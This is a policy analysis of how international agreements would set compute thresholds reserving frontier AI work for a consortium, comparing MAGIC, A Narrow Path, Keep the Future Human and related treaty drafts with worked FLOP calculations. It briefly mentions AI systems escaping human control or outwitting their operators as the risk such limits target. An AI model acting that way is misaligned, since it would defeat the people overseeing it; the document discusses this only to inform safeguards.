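# Where to draw the line around AI work reserved for an international consortium

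## What a reserved frontier is and how AI work is measured

Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have proposed giving one international institution the sole right to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. Companies, states and researchers outside it would have to stay below a stated limit. Proponents usually argue that very capable general-purpose systems could help people make weapons or could slip out of human control, and that developers racing each other will skimp on safety. They say one laboratory under joint control would end the race to build the most advanced systems and leave ordinary AI work open to everyone. The reserved frontier is the work that only this institution, the consortium, may do. An outside developer is anyone who doesn't belong to the consortium.

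*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found that most set a limit on the computation used to train a model and require oversight above it. Some add a higher limit, above which only an international laboratory may work. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would reserve work above 10^23 operations for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and ban all development above 2.5 × 10^25, so its reserved frontier lies between those two limits. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a Multinational AGI Consortium whose reserved frontier would start higher than Bilge's (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Duncan Cass-Beggs and his co-authors would have a joint laboratory take over where the risk stops being "tolerable", without setting a numerical limit.

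Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish strict thresholds, above which an agreement prohibits the activity, from regulated ones, above which a developer needs a licence or accepts monitoring. The edge of a reserved frontier is a strict threshold for developers outside the consortium. Koopmanschap and Barten list a strict limit on training for four proposals, and these limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

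A ban on building something needs a test that an inspector can apply before anyone has built it. If a developer learns only after training that a model was over the line, the forbidden model already exists, and its weights, the numbers that make it up, are in a file that is easy to copy or steal. The developer also needs to know where the line is before spending the money. A model's abilities are hard to predict, but the developer has to plan and pay for the computation in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) favours limits on computation because it is an input that a regulator can count early enough to step in, though the paper concedes that it is an indirect proxy for risk. Counting is easiest where the developer rents its chips. Cloud companies bill by the hour, so they can readily work out a customer's running total, as *Oversight for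 Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out.

### Counting the operations in a training run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the model reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training program corrects the parameters as it goes. For every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two floating-point operations, or FLOP. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, so four more. The standard approximation for training compute follows directly:

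C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

These are about the dimensions of Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (anyone may download its weights). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of training runs, places it among the models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with those dimensions. It would fall below the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for presuming "systemic risk", but well inside Bilge's reserved band.

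Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, N in the formula counts only the active parameters. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters but only 80 billion active ones, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), so a rule that used the total would overstate the size of its training run by a factor of 35.

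An inspector who doesn't know the number of tokens can instead multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time and the share of that speed they actually reach. Exame reports 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips running for 38 days. At roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second each, in the 16-bit number format common in training, they could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Real runs reach only part of that. If the share was between 15% and 45%, the total was between 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the engineers used 8-bit numbers, at which the chips run twice as fast, both figures double. An outside estimate can therefore easily be off by a factor of three or more, and a treaty that counts in FLOP also has to specify the number format.

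Computing speed and total computation are easy to confuse because people write FLOPS, FLOPs and FLOP/s almost interchangeably. FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips, and FLOP measures the total number of operations it performs. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention regulatory figures of 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a run. At full speed, such a cluster would reach that total in 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. A speed limit is attractive because an inspector can check it by looking at the building before any run begins.

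Outside a treaty, most measurement of training compute is guesswork. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that the developers of most well-known commercial models do not publish their training FLOP. When Epoch AI lacks the inputs for the formula, it infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores, and an image or video model's compute from evidence such as user preference tests. This is reasonable for a database, but it depends on what the finished model can do, so it can't help an inspector who has to decide in advance. A consortium would need declarations from developers and some way to verify them.

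### Pre-training, post-training and inference

The formula best describes pre-training, the long first run in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on fewer, more specialised examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program rewards success. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. It skips the corrections made in training, so it takes only about two operations per active parameter per token. The 70-billion-parameter model would have to process 45 trillion tokens before inference had used as much computation as training.

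Scholefield and colleagues note that people who favour compute limits disagree about which of these stages should count. The choice has become harder to avoid. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because at the time the company gained more from scaling up post-training than from a bigger pre-training run. Inference matters because many models answer better when they can compute for longer, and training totals don't include that compute. Chip speed doesn't measure inference well either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that gains in inference performance can be much larger than FLOP/s suggests.

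Epoch AI's figures also cover only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. With those experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI had to estimate the split between final runs and all other research from the companies' financial disclosures.

A compute rule has to say whether a model's total includes the computation used to train any earlier model it builds on. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fifteen-thousandth of the original run. Counted alone, that is below every numerical limit in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. If the original run is included, the total is about as large as the original model's, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes it on a few chips has done frontier work. Distillation raises the same difficulty.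 A developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one so that it picks up some of the existing model's abilities, but the new model's total leaves out the computation used to train the existing one.

### The largest known runs

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or some eighty times the worked example. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. If compute had kept growing at that pace after Grok 4, a training run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025. The turn to post-training may be part of the reason no such run is known, but a larger part is probably that developers haven't disclosed how much compute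 they used.

Grok 4 also shows why compute should not be treated as a measure of ability. It had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. Such improvements increase algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces.

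### Ways to draw the line

A fixed threshold is an absolute number of operations, such as 10^25 FLOP. Someone has to add up the operations of the planned run before it starts, using the declared model, data and chips, and then meter the chips so that the run doesn't overshoot. How low the threshold can be set depends partly on whether inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten find that computing facilities become hard to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip). A thousand H100s at 40% of their rated speed perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month. Enforcing a limit that low therefore relies on tracking chips from the factory onward, because inspectors can't count on finding the facility.

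Relative thresholds move with the field. For example, an outside developer might have to stay below a tenth of the training compute of the best existing model, or a year behind it in ability. Applying such a threshold requires measuring the outside project before it begins, and measuring the leading model at the start and again whenever the lead changes. If the leading model belongs to the consortium and its details are secret, outside developers can't work out their own limit, so the consortium has to publish it.

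A capability threshold sets the limit at something a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, whatever it took to build the model. Examiners have to test the model itself, so the earliest they can do so is on copies saved partway through training. This kind of threshold targets the danger directly, but the tests are weak. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the results, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Righetti's point that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still not be dangerous, since answering biology questions falls far short of helping a novice make a working weapon. The campaign group PauseAI includes expected capabilities in its threshold, which would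 allow a check in advance, but it admits that they are hard to predict and that the rule is hard to enforce.

Finally, a treaty can list activities or techniques, such as research on systems that automate AI research. Inspectors must determine what people and machines are doing and whether it matches an entry on the list, both before a project begins and throughout it. A list can cover dangerous work that needs little computation, but its drafters have to foresee the technique, and developers have a strong incentive to describe a restricted project as something else.

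Several of these measures can be combined. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) treats training compute as an "initial filter", an easy first check that picks out the models worth a closer look. This is sensible for a licensing system, where the closer look corrects the filter's mistakes, but an exclusive right based on compute alone would leave those mistakes uncorrected.

### The two errors

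A line can reserve harmless work, so that outside developers lose safe research and products, and it can leave dangerous work open. Suppose one laboratory wants to use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a weather model, and another wants to use 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that breaks into computer systems. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would reserve the weather model and leave the hacking model open. No other compute limit would get both right, because the harmless run is the larger one. Lowering the limit to 10^23 would reserve the hacking model, but it would keep the weather model reserved and add every harmless run between 10^23 and 10^24. Raising it to 10^25 would open the weather model to outside developers, but it would also open every dangerous run between 10^24 and 10^25 and leave the hacking model open.

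Lowering a compute limit can move runs into the reserved category but never out of it. The number of harmless runs reserved therefore rises or stays the same, while the number of dangerous runs left unreserved falls or stays the same. Raising the limit has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors at once, a treaty needs a measure that tracks danger more closely than compute does, or another criterion alongside compute.

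*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same trade-off using the figures of its day. A limit above the frontier, at 10^26 operations, would allow everything up to the point where novel and unpredictable abilities appear. A limit at the frontier, at 10^25, may already be too late for some dangerous abilities. A limit below the frontier, at 10^24, is the most cautious but may burden developers for no benefit. The paper gives these figures as operations per second, but they are clearly totals.

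Where to set the line depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous run or to catch a harmless one. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements mostly start oversight at a lower threshold than domestic rules do, between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, compared with 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Someone who thinks dangerous runs could end in human extinction will accept many false alarms. However, the executive order only required developers to report their runs, whereas a false alarm under an exclusive right would stop an outside developer's project entirely. That is a reason to set the line for an exclusive right higher than one for reporting, or to base it on a better measure than compute.

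Both errors also grow over time if the limit stays fixed. As chips get cheaper and budgets rise, more ordinary projects cross it. The first model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. For limits far below the frontier, such as 10^23, it warns that the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections, so it is unclear exactly how much work a low limit would reserve. More efficient algorithms also let developers do more under the same limit. *Data-Centric AI Governance* gives the example of Pixelfly, a training method that cut a model's parameters and training FLOP without reducing its accuracy at recognising images.

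One remedy is to count "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms, but that requires measuring the algorithms. The other is to keep revising the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would convene an expert panel regularly, and the EU AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months. Many training projects take longer than that to go from plan to finished model, so a developer could start a project that is permitted and find that it no longer is by the time it finishes.

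## The Multinational AGI Consortium: a fixed training limit of 10^24 FLOP

The simplest way to reserve frontier AI work for a consortium is to set one limit on training compute and forbid everyone else to exceed it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed this in October 2023 in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They reject audits of finished models as the main safeguard, because a system could gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. They describe MAGIC's work as research "beyond a defined capability level", but they would limit outside developers by the number of operations used in training.

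Hausenloy and colleagues outline two thresholds for total training compute. The government of the country where a run takes place would closely monitor runs above the lower "Frontier Threshold", demand reports on them and audit them regularly. Runs above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be prohibited by default. They suggest that cloud companies should block runs at 10^24 FLOP, so that number belongs to the Horizon Threshold. They give no number for the Frontier Threshold.

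The proposal's only argument for 10^24 FLOP is that it suits the compute frontier models used at the time, but the limit was well below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP and considers GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, similar. On that estimate, GPT-4's training had already used ten to forty times the limit when the proposal was made.

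Member states would require cloud companies to stop any training run above 10^24 FLOP on their territory. According to Hausenloy and colleagues, this needs no new domestic monitoring, because the companies already count the computing their customers use. That works for a customer with one account, but a developer could split a run between companies. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take a thousand H100s a month and cost only about $1.4 million at an assumed two dollars per chip-hour. The developer could train for a week with one company, then move the partly trained model to another, and no single company would have a record of the whole run. The requirement also would not cover a developer that trains on its own chips.

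For the longer term, the proposal adds a register of advanced chips and controls on exporting chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that don't join the consortium. It cites an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could assemble the compute for a state-of-the-art model. Far more actors can afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

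Hausenloy and colleagues admit that the limit works only while compute remains a good guide to how advanced a model is. They propose that MAGIC lower the limit as better algorithms make advanced models smaller and cheaper, but they don't say how fast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later draft agreement addresses that question. MAGIC's own research could also make a lower limit necessary. One of its aims would be to match existing abilities with smaller models, and Hausenloy and colleagues warn that outsiders who learned the methods could apply them to their own largest models.

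### The draft treaty

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combines the consortium with a global cap on compute. Only MAGIC may train models above a "moratorium threshold". A company whose model exceeds a lower "danger threshold" must convince a regulator that the model is acceptably safe. A version of the report dated September 2025, which lists Miotti as the only author, recommends a moratorium at 10^24 FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT" (Miotti, 2025).

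Miotti's reasons for the limit are that computing power is reaching the level that the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1998 would match the human brain, that GPT-4 scores in the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, that some leading developers expect AGI within a few years, and that most AI development needs far less than 10^24 FLOP. The first three are reasons to set a limit soon, but they give little guidance on where to set it and would support 10^23 or 10^25 about equally well. Miotti also writes that AGI could emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold is "too low", but with a ceiling on compute, that danger comes from setting it too high.

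*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) turned the scheme into treaty articles, with the moratorium at 10^24 FLOP and the danger threshold at 10^21. Eight H100s, which fit in one server, pass 10^21 FLOP in less than four days. A university group training a model on that server for four days would have to show that it follows safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

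*Taking control* goes further in this middle zone by requiring affirmative evidence of safety, which Miotti concedes AI experts do not know how to provide. A regulator who applied that standard literally to the treaty's numbers would approve nothing above 10^21 FLOP, so the real limit for outside developers would be a thousand times lower than the official one. In practice, regulators would probably accept that a small model is safe because many like it have done no harm, which is sensible but a much weaker test than the one *Taking control* describes.

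The draft treaty also moves the line by defining a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading, most of the operations in a modern run wouldn't count. A rule for converting between these formats would fix this.

It also obliges states to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the moratorium threshold, so GPT-4 would have had to go out of service. Each time the parties lowered the threshold, some existing models would become illegal to keep, including open-weight models that thousands of people had already downloaded.

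The treaty bans human-level AI regardless of how much compute was used to train it, and defines this as human-level performance on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks" that isn't limited to a narrow domain. GPT-4 arguably met this definition, since Miotti himself uses its exam results to show that current systems match people on a variety of intellectual tasks. The treaty includes no test for human-level performance, so the amount of AI work this clause reserves could range from almost none to a great deal, depending on who interprets it.

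The draft contains no explicit exemption for a consortium. It commits states to negotiate an international agency that would study very powerful systems and adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. States would also review the threshold at a conference at least once a year, but the draft leaves unclear whether the conference or the agency makes the final decision. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^27 FLOP for Miotti's later proposal, up from 10^24.

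### Limits that bind the consortium too

Bilge's proposal reserves training runs above a tenth of MAGIC's threshold for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which could not itself exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues report that the laboratory would also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it could train a model of roughly GPT-4's size, but not one like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

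*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) sorts AI systems into four tiers by risk instead of compute. Systems of negligible risk need no international rules, and those of manageable risk need a licence under common standards. Only an international joint laboratory may train or run systems of "tolerable" risk, so an outside developer who obtained the weights of such a model could not lawfully use it. Nobody may develop systems of unacceptable risk until better safeguards exist.

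| Institution | Open | Overseen or licensed | Reserved | Barred to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Below the Frontier Threshold (no number) | From there to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 | No stated limit |
| Agency in the draft treaty | Below 10^21 | 10^21 to 10^24 | No explicit exemption | Above 10^24, and human-level AI at any compute |
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Below 10^23 | No separate zone | 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 | Above 2.5 × 10^25 |
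| Joint laboratory under the framework convention | Negligible risk | Manageable risk | Tolerable risk | Unacceptable risk |

A limit based on risk can loosen or tighten. If safety research advances faster than AI's abilities, Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect few or no systems to need the joint laboratory. If abilities advance faster, many systems would need it, and the laboratory itself would refrain from training the most powerful models possible. MAGIC's compute limit only gets lower as algorithms improve, even if someone finds a way to make large models safe.

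The drawback is that an outside developer can't measure the risk of a planned training run. A scientific commission would have to estimate it from ability tests and proxies such as training compute, so the licensing rules would probably reintroduce a numerical limit. Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that the estimation methods are in their infancy and want decisions to follow the most conservative of the reasonable estimates. Experts disagree enormously about the risk from advanced AI, so under that rule the most pessimistic experts whom the commission considered reasonable would effectively set the limit. They might well put all frontier development in the barred tier.

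### What 10^24 FLOP would reserve today

Every leading model of recent years is far above the limit. Epoch AI estimates training compute at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, 5 × 10^25 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, though it calls the Opus figure speculative. These figures are 25 to 150 times the limit, and Grok 4's is about 500 times the limit.

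The total number of models above 10^24 FLOP is less certain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there were 50 to 100 in mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, exceeds the limit. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast in April 2025 that 103 to 306 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, all of which would also exceed the limit.

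Epoch AI concluded from an earlier count that monitoring thresholds may have to rise over time to stay focused on the most capable models. MAGIC would lower its threshold because it has a different purpose. A regulator with a small staff wants to examine the few dozen leading models, whereas MAGIC wants to keep everyone else below a certain level of ability, a level that takes less compute to reach each year. MAGIC's approach is consistent, but the amount of reserved work would grow both as budgets rise and as the limit falls.

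The limit would leave a fair amount of AI work open to outside developers. The smaller Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and falls under the limit, while the 70-billion-parameter version, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, exceeds it. Some permitted models would be more capable than the drafters probably had in mind in 2023. Microsoft's Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. In Microsoft's own tests, it beat GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Part of its training text came from GPT-4o, whose compute doesn't count towards Phi-4's total. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore no longer keep outside developers below GPT-4's level in every field.

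### Narrow models above the line

Hausenloy and colleagues say the limit would not affect narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. They are right about these two examples, since such models usually train on a tiny fraction of 10^24 FLOP. Most large models are also general. Of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP in Epoch AI's earlier count, 69 were language models and 5 more combined language with images.

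Biology is the difficult case. ESM3, a model of proteins from the company EvolutionaryScale, has 98 billion parameters in its largest version and took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. With each letter as one token, the standard formula gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

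Both would be reserved. The smaller Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion letters of training data, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which is roughly Bilge's threshold. Lowering MAGIC's threshold modestly would reserve other scientific models that are open today.

Neither model is a plausible step towards a general system that escapes human control, which is the danger MAGIC is meant to prevent. But a model that designs proteins or genomes might help someone design a toxin or a virus. For that reason, Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. A compute limit doesn't depend on what data a model is trained on, so a smaller model trained on those viruses would still be allowed outside the consortium.

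Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC's first results to come from narrow scientific systems, such as an extension of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would give MAGIC a monopoly on the largest models of this kind, which probably no one intended.

The obvious remedy is an exception for narrow work. *Article IV* of a later draft agreement would let a supervising agency authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, if two thirds of its executive council agree. This would probably allow ESM3. But someone would have to decide what counts as narrow. The hard cases will be general language models that a developer has trained further on medical records and describes as medical technology.

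### Whether the consortium should be exempt

People support a compute limit mainly because they think nobody knows how to build very capable AI safely. It is then unclear why an international laboratory should be allowed to try. If the limit is so low that runs somewhat above it are certainly harmless, banning those runs protects nobody, and governments will want to cross it for their own medical or military projects. If the limit is high enough to allow all those projects, the runs above it may be catastrophic, whoever does them. Guards and an isolated network are a poor defence against a system that can outwit its operators. A ban without exceptions is also easier to justify in public, because no country has to accept a risk that somebody else controls.

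The danger of a training run depends on who carries it out and how, as well as on its size. The total risk also depends on the number of runs. If thirty developers each make one run, and each run has an independent 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3%. If the consortium makes the only run, the chance is 0.1%, even if its scientists are no more careful than anyone else. They also have no competitor to beat, so they can wait, and a sealed facility makes it harder to steal the weights.

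Hausenloy and colleagues also propose that MAGIC begin with models at about GPT-4's level and try to build equally capable systems that are provably safe. It would move on to more capable systems slowly, and only after that succeeded. If the proof failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Models at GPT-4's level have been in public use for more than three years, so starting there adds little risk.

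This answer works for runs whose risk is small but not negligible. The first half of the objection also fails for these runs, because the ban protects people by preventing many small risks from adding up. But if a single run has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, cutting thirty runs to one does not justify permitting that one. An exemption therefore needs an upper limit, and Bilge and Cass-Beggs and colleagues provide one.

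MAGIC's own rule requires it to stop when it can't prove safety. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they hope to use, and that these can't compete with conventional models given more compute. If MAGIC's directors followed the rule strictly, they might never get past GPT-4's level, but nothing else in the proposal would stop them if they relaxed it. Under the framework convention, the joint laboratory would need permission from a political council, advised by a separate agency, before it trained anything above the licensed limit. This is better because the people who want to train the model wouldn't decide alone whether it is safe.

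The complaint that a low limit blocks work that states want has become harder to answer since 2023, because protein and DNA models have reached 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues mention one partial solution, a "compute bank" through which outsiders could use MAGIC's computers remotely. A drug company could then train a large protein model lawfully, but it would have to let MAGIC monitor how it used the computers, and MAGIC would have to choose which companies got time on them.

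## A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human: limits on computing speed as well as training

The 2023 plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium limited each training run to 10^24 operations (FLOP). It did not limit how fast a developer's computers could work or how much computation a finished model could use. Two later proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, also limit speed, and both allow a thousand times more computation in training.

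*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by Andrea Miotti and several co-authors, is a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for twenty years. It sets four conditions: no AI systems that improve other AI systems, none that can break out of the environment they run in, none whose abilities can't be bounded, and none that reach a superhuman level at general tasks. Countries would first pass laws and set up regulators, then create international institutions so that rivalry between states doesn't undo the controls. One of these institutions, GUARD (the Global Unit for AI Research and Development), would be the consortium.

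*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes similar limits without a consortium. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Under his proposal, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee large-scale training and use of AI, and nobody could work above the limits until states agreed to raise them. Aguirre doubts that any existing institution could house such work without inviting an attack from rival powers. This objection is weaker if the rival powers own the laboratory together. Aguirre says he would also support *A Narrow Path*, though he thinks it needs more political will.

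### The limits compared

Koopmanschap and Barten list these figures for the two proposals:

| | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|
| Training prohibited above | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed prohibited above | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Training regulated from | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Speed regulated from | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

All four numbers attributed to Aguirre match his essay. Koopmanschap and Barten describe his two lower thresholds as licensing, which is only partly right. A developer above 10^25 FLOP would have to register and report, but whether it needed a licence would depend on what the model can do. A fast-connected cluster of 10^18 FLOP/s would need something like a licence, because its chips would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that *A Narrow Path* would require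 a licence for post-training that makes a model more capable, however few operations it takes.

No publicly known model has been trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 used about half that much, and the large protein and DNA models that the 2023 limit would have reserved for the consortium used hundreds of times less. At the chip prices assumed earlier for the 2023 limit, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion, so the new limit would constrain only a handful of companies and governments.

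Growth in training runs explains little of the thousandfold rise in Miotti's limit. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, or roughly elevenfold between October 2023 and April 2025, the date of the edition that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. At that rate, a thousandfold rise would have taken more than four years. More likely, Miotti and his co-authors changed the limit's purpose. A ban above 10^24 would have outlawed GPT-4, whereas a ban above 10^27 outlaws no known model and is much easier for a government to accept. The licences, the speed limit and the ban on AI that improves AI then provide some of the protection that the training limit once provided alone. Miotti probably didn't come to think models between 10^24 and 10^27 were safe, since the September 2025 version of *Taking control* still recommends 10^24.

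### What a speed limit adds

The shortest possible training run is the total number of operations divided by the speed of the cluster:

10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP/s = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years.

At a more realistic 40% of rated speed, a cluster at Aguirre's speed limit would take more than nine months to reach the official training limit, and a cluster at the 10^19 FLOP/s limit in *A Narrow Path* would take nearly eight years. No company would spend eight years training one model, so for a single cluster, the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* restricts training more than the official training limit does. In six months at 40%, that cluster would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixteenth of the official training limit. A cluster at Aguirre's speed limit would perform 6 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time, slightly more than it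 took to train Grok 4.

Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 chips with a combined rated speed of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is four times the limit in *A Narrow Path*, although the run probably used no more than about 6% of the training compute the plan permits. *Keep the Future Human* would allow both the cluster and the run.

A slow run gives inspectors time to notice it and governments time to react. The speed limit also applies to everything the chips do, including post-training and experiments, so inspectors don't have to work out where one training run ends and another begins. Aguirre also argues that a system operating much faster than its overseers is hard for them to control.

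An inspector can also check a large cluster from outside. Ten thousand H100s, together about 10^19 FLOP/s, draw some 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for finding data centres in satellite images recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The prohibition in *A Narrow Path* therefore starts at about the smallest size at which satellite images are useful, though an owner who deliberately hid a facility of that size might succeed. The paper's licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s is about a hundred H100s, which fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. To find a cluster that small, a regulator would have to know who bought the chips.

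The number format matters for speed limits too. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. A hundred B200s reach only about a quarter of that speed in the 16-bit numbers common in training, and they get close to it only in 4-bit numbers, which developers use mainly to run finished models. The same cluster could therefore be above the threshold when running a model and below it when training one.

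### What inference-time compute does to a training limit

A finished model can do more if it is allowed more computation. The simplest way is to let it reason for longer before answering, so that it can write out intermediate steps, check them and try another approach if they fail. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section needs about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A 500-token answer takes 7 × 10^13 FLOP, and an answer after 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much. If the developer has trained the model to reason, the longer attempt is much more likely to solve a hard mathematics problem. The training total is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in both cases.

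The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* classes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that works this way, as near the frontier. It puts R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, 1/250 of the training limit in the two proposals. R1 shows how little training a strong reasoning model can need, though the low figure is partly due to efficient design and not only to reasoning.

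Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2% and k = 200, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. In practice the formula overestimates this chance, because a model that lacks the necessary idea will probably fail every time. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but hard for a business plan or a medical diagnosis. Hacking is a difficult case for a limit meant to prevent misuse, because the attacker can see whether a break-in worked and needs only one success.

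A developer can also divide a project among many copies of a model. Suppose a cluster rated at 10^19 FLOP/s reaches a tenth of that speed while running the 70-billion-parameter model. It would produce about 7 million tokens a second, enough for some 140,000 copies that each write 50 tokens a second. A cluster at Aguirre's limit could run 1.4 million copies. They wouldn't have any ability that a single copy lacks, but together they could search a very large amount of software for weaknesses in a day.

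A training total doesn't include the computation used for inference, and a rule can't add a standard allowance for it because inference doesn't replace training at a fixed rate. A thousand extra tries may help as much as using a much larger model on one task but may not help at all on another.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if developers use the extra computation to serve customers, a regulator who looks only at training compute misses much of what determines a system's ability. If they use it inside the laboratory to produce better training material, the effects are harder to predict and could include AI systems that improve their successors quickly. In this second case, a model uses a lot of computation to produce long answers, and the next model trains on them and learns to give similar answers with less computation. A training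 total that leaves out the computation used to produce the data would be far too low.

### Aguirre's way of counting

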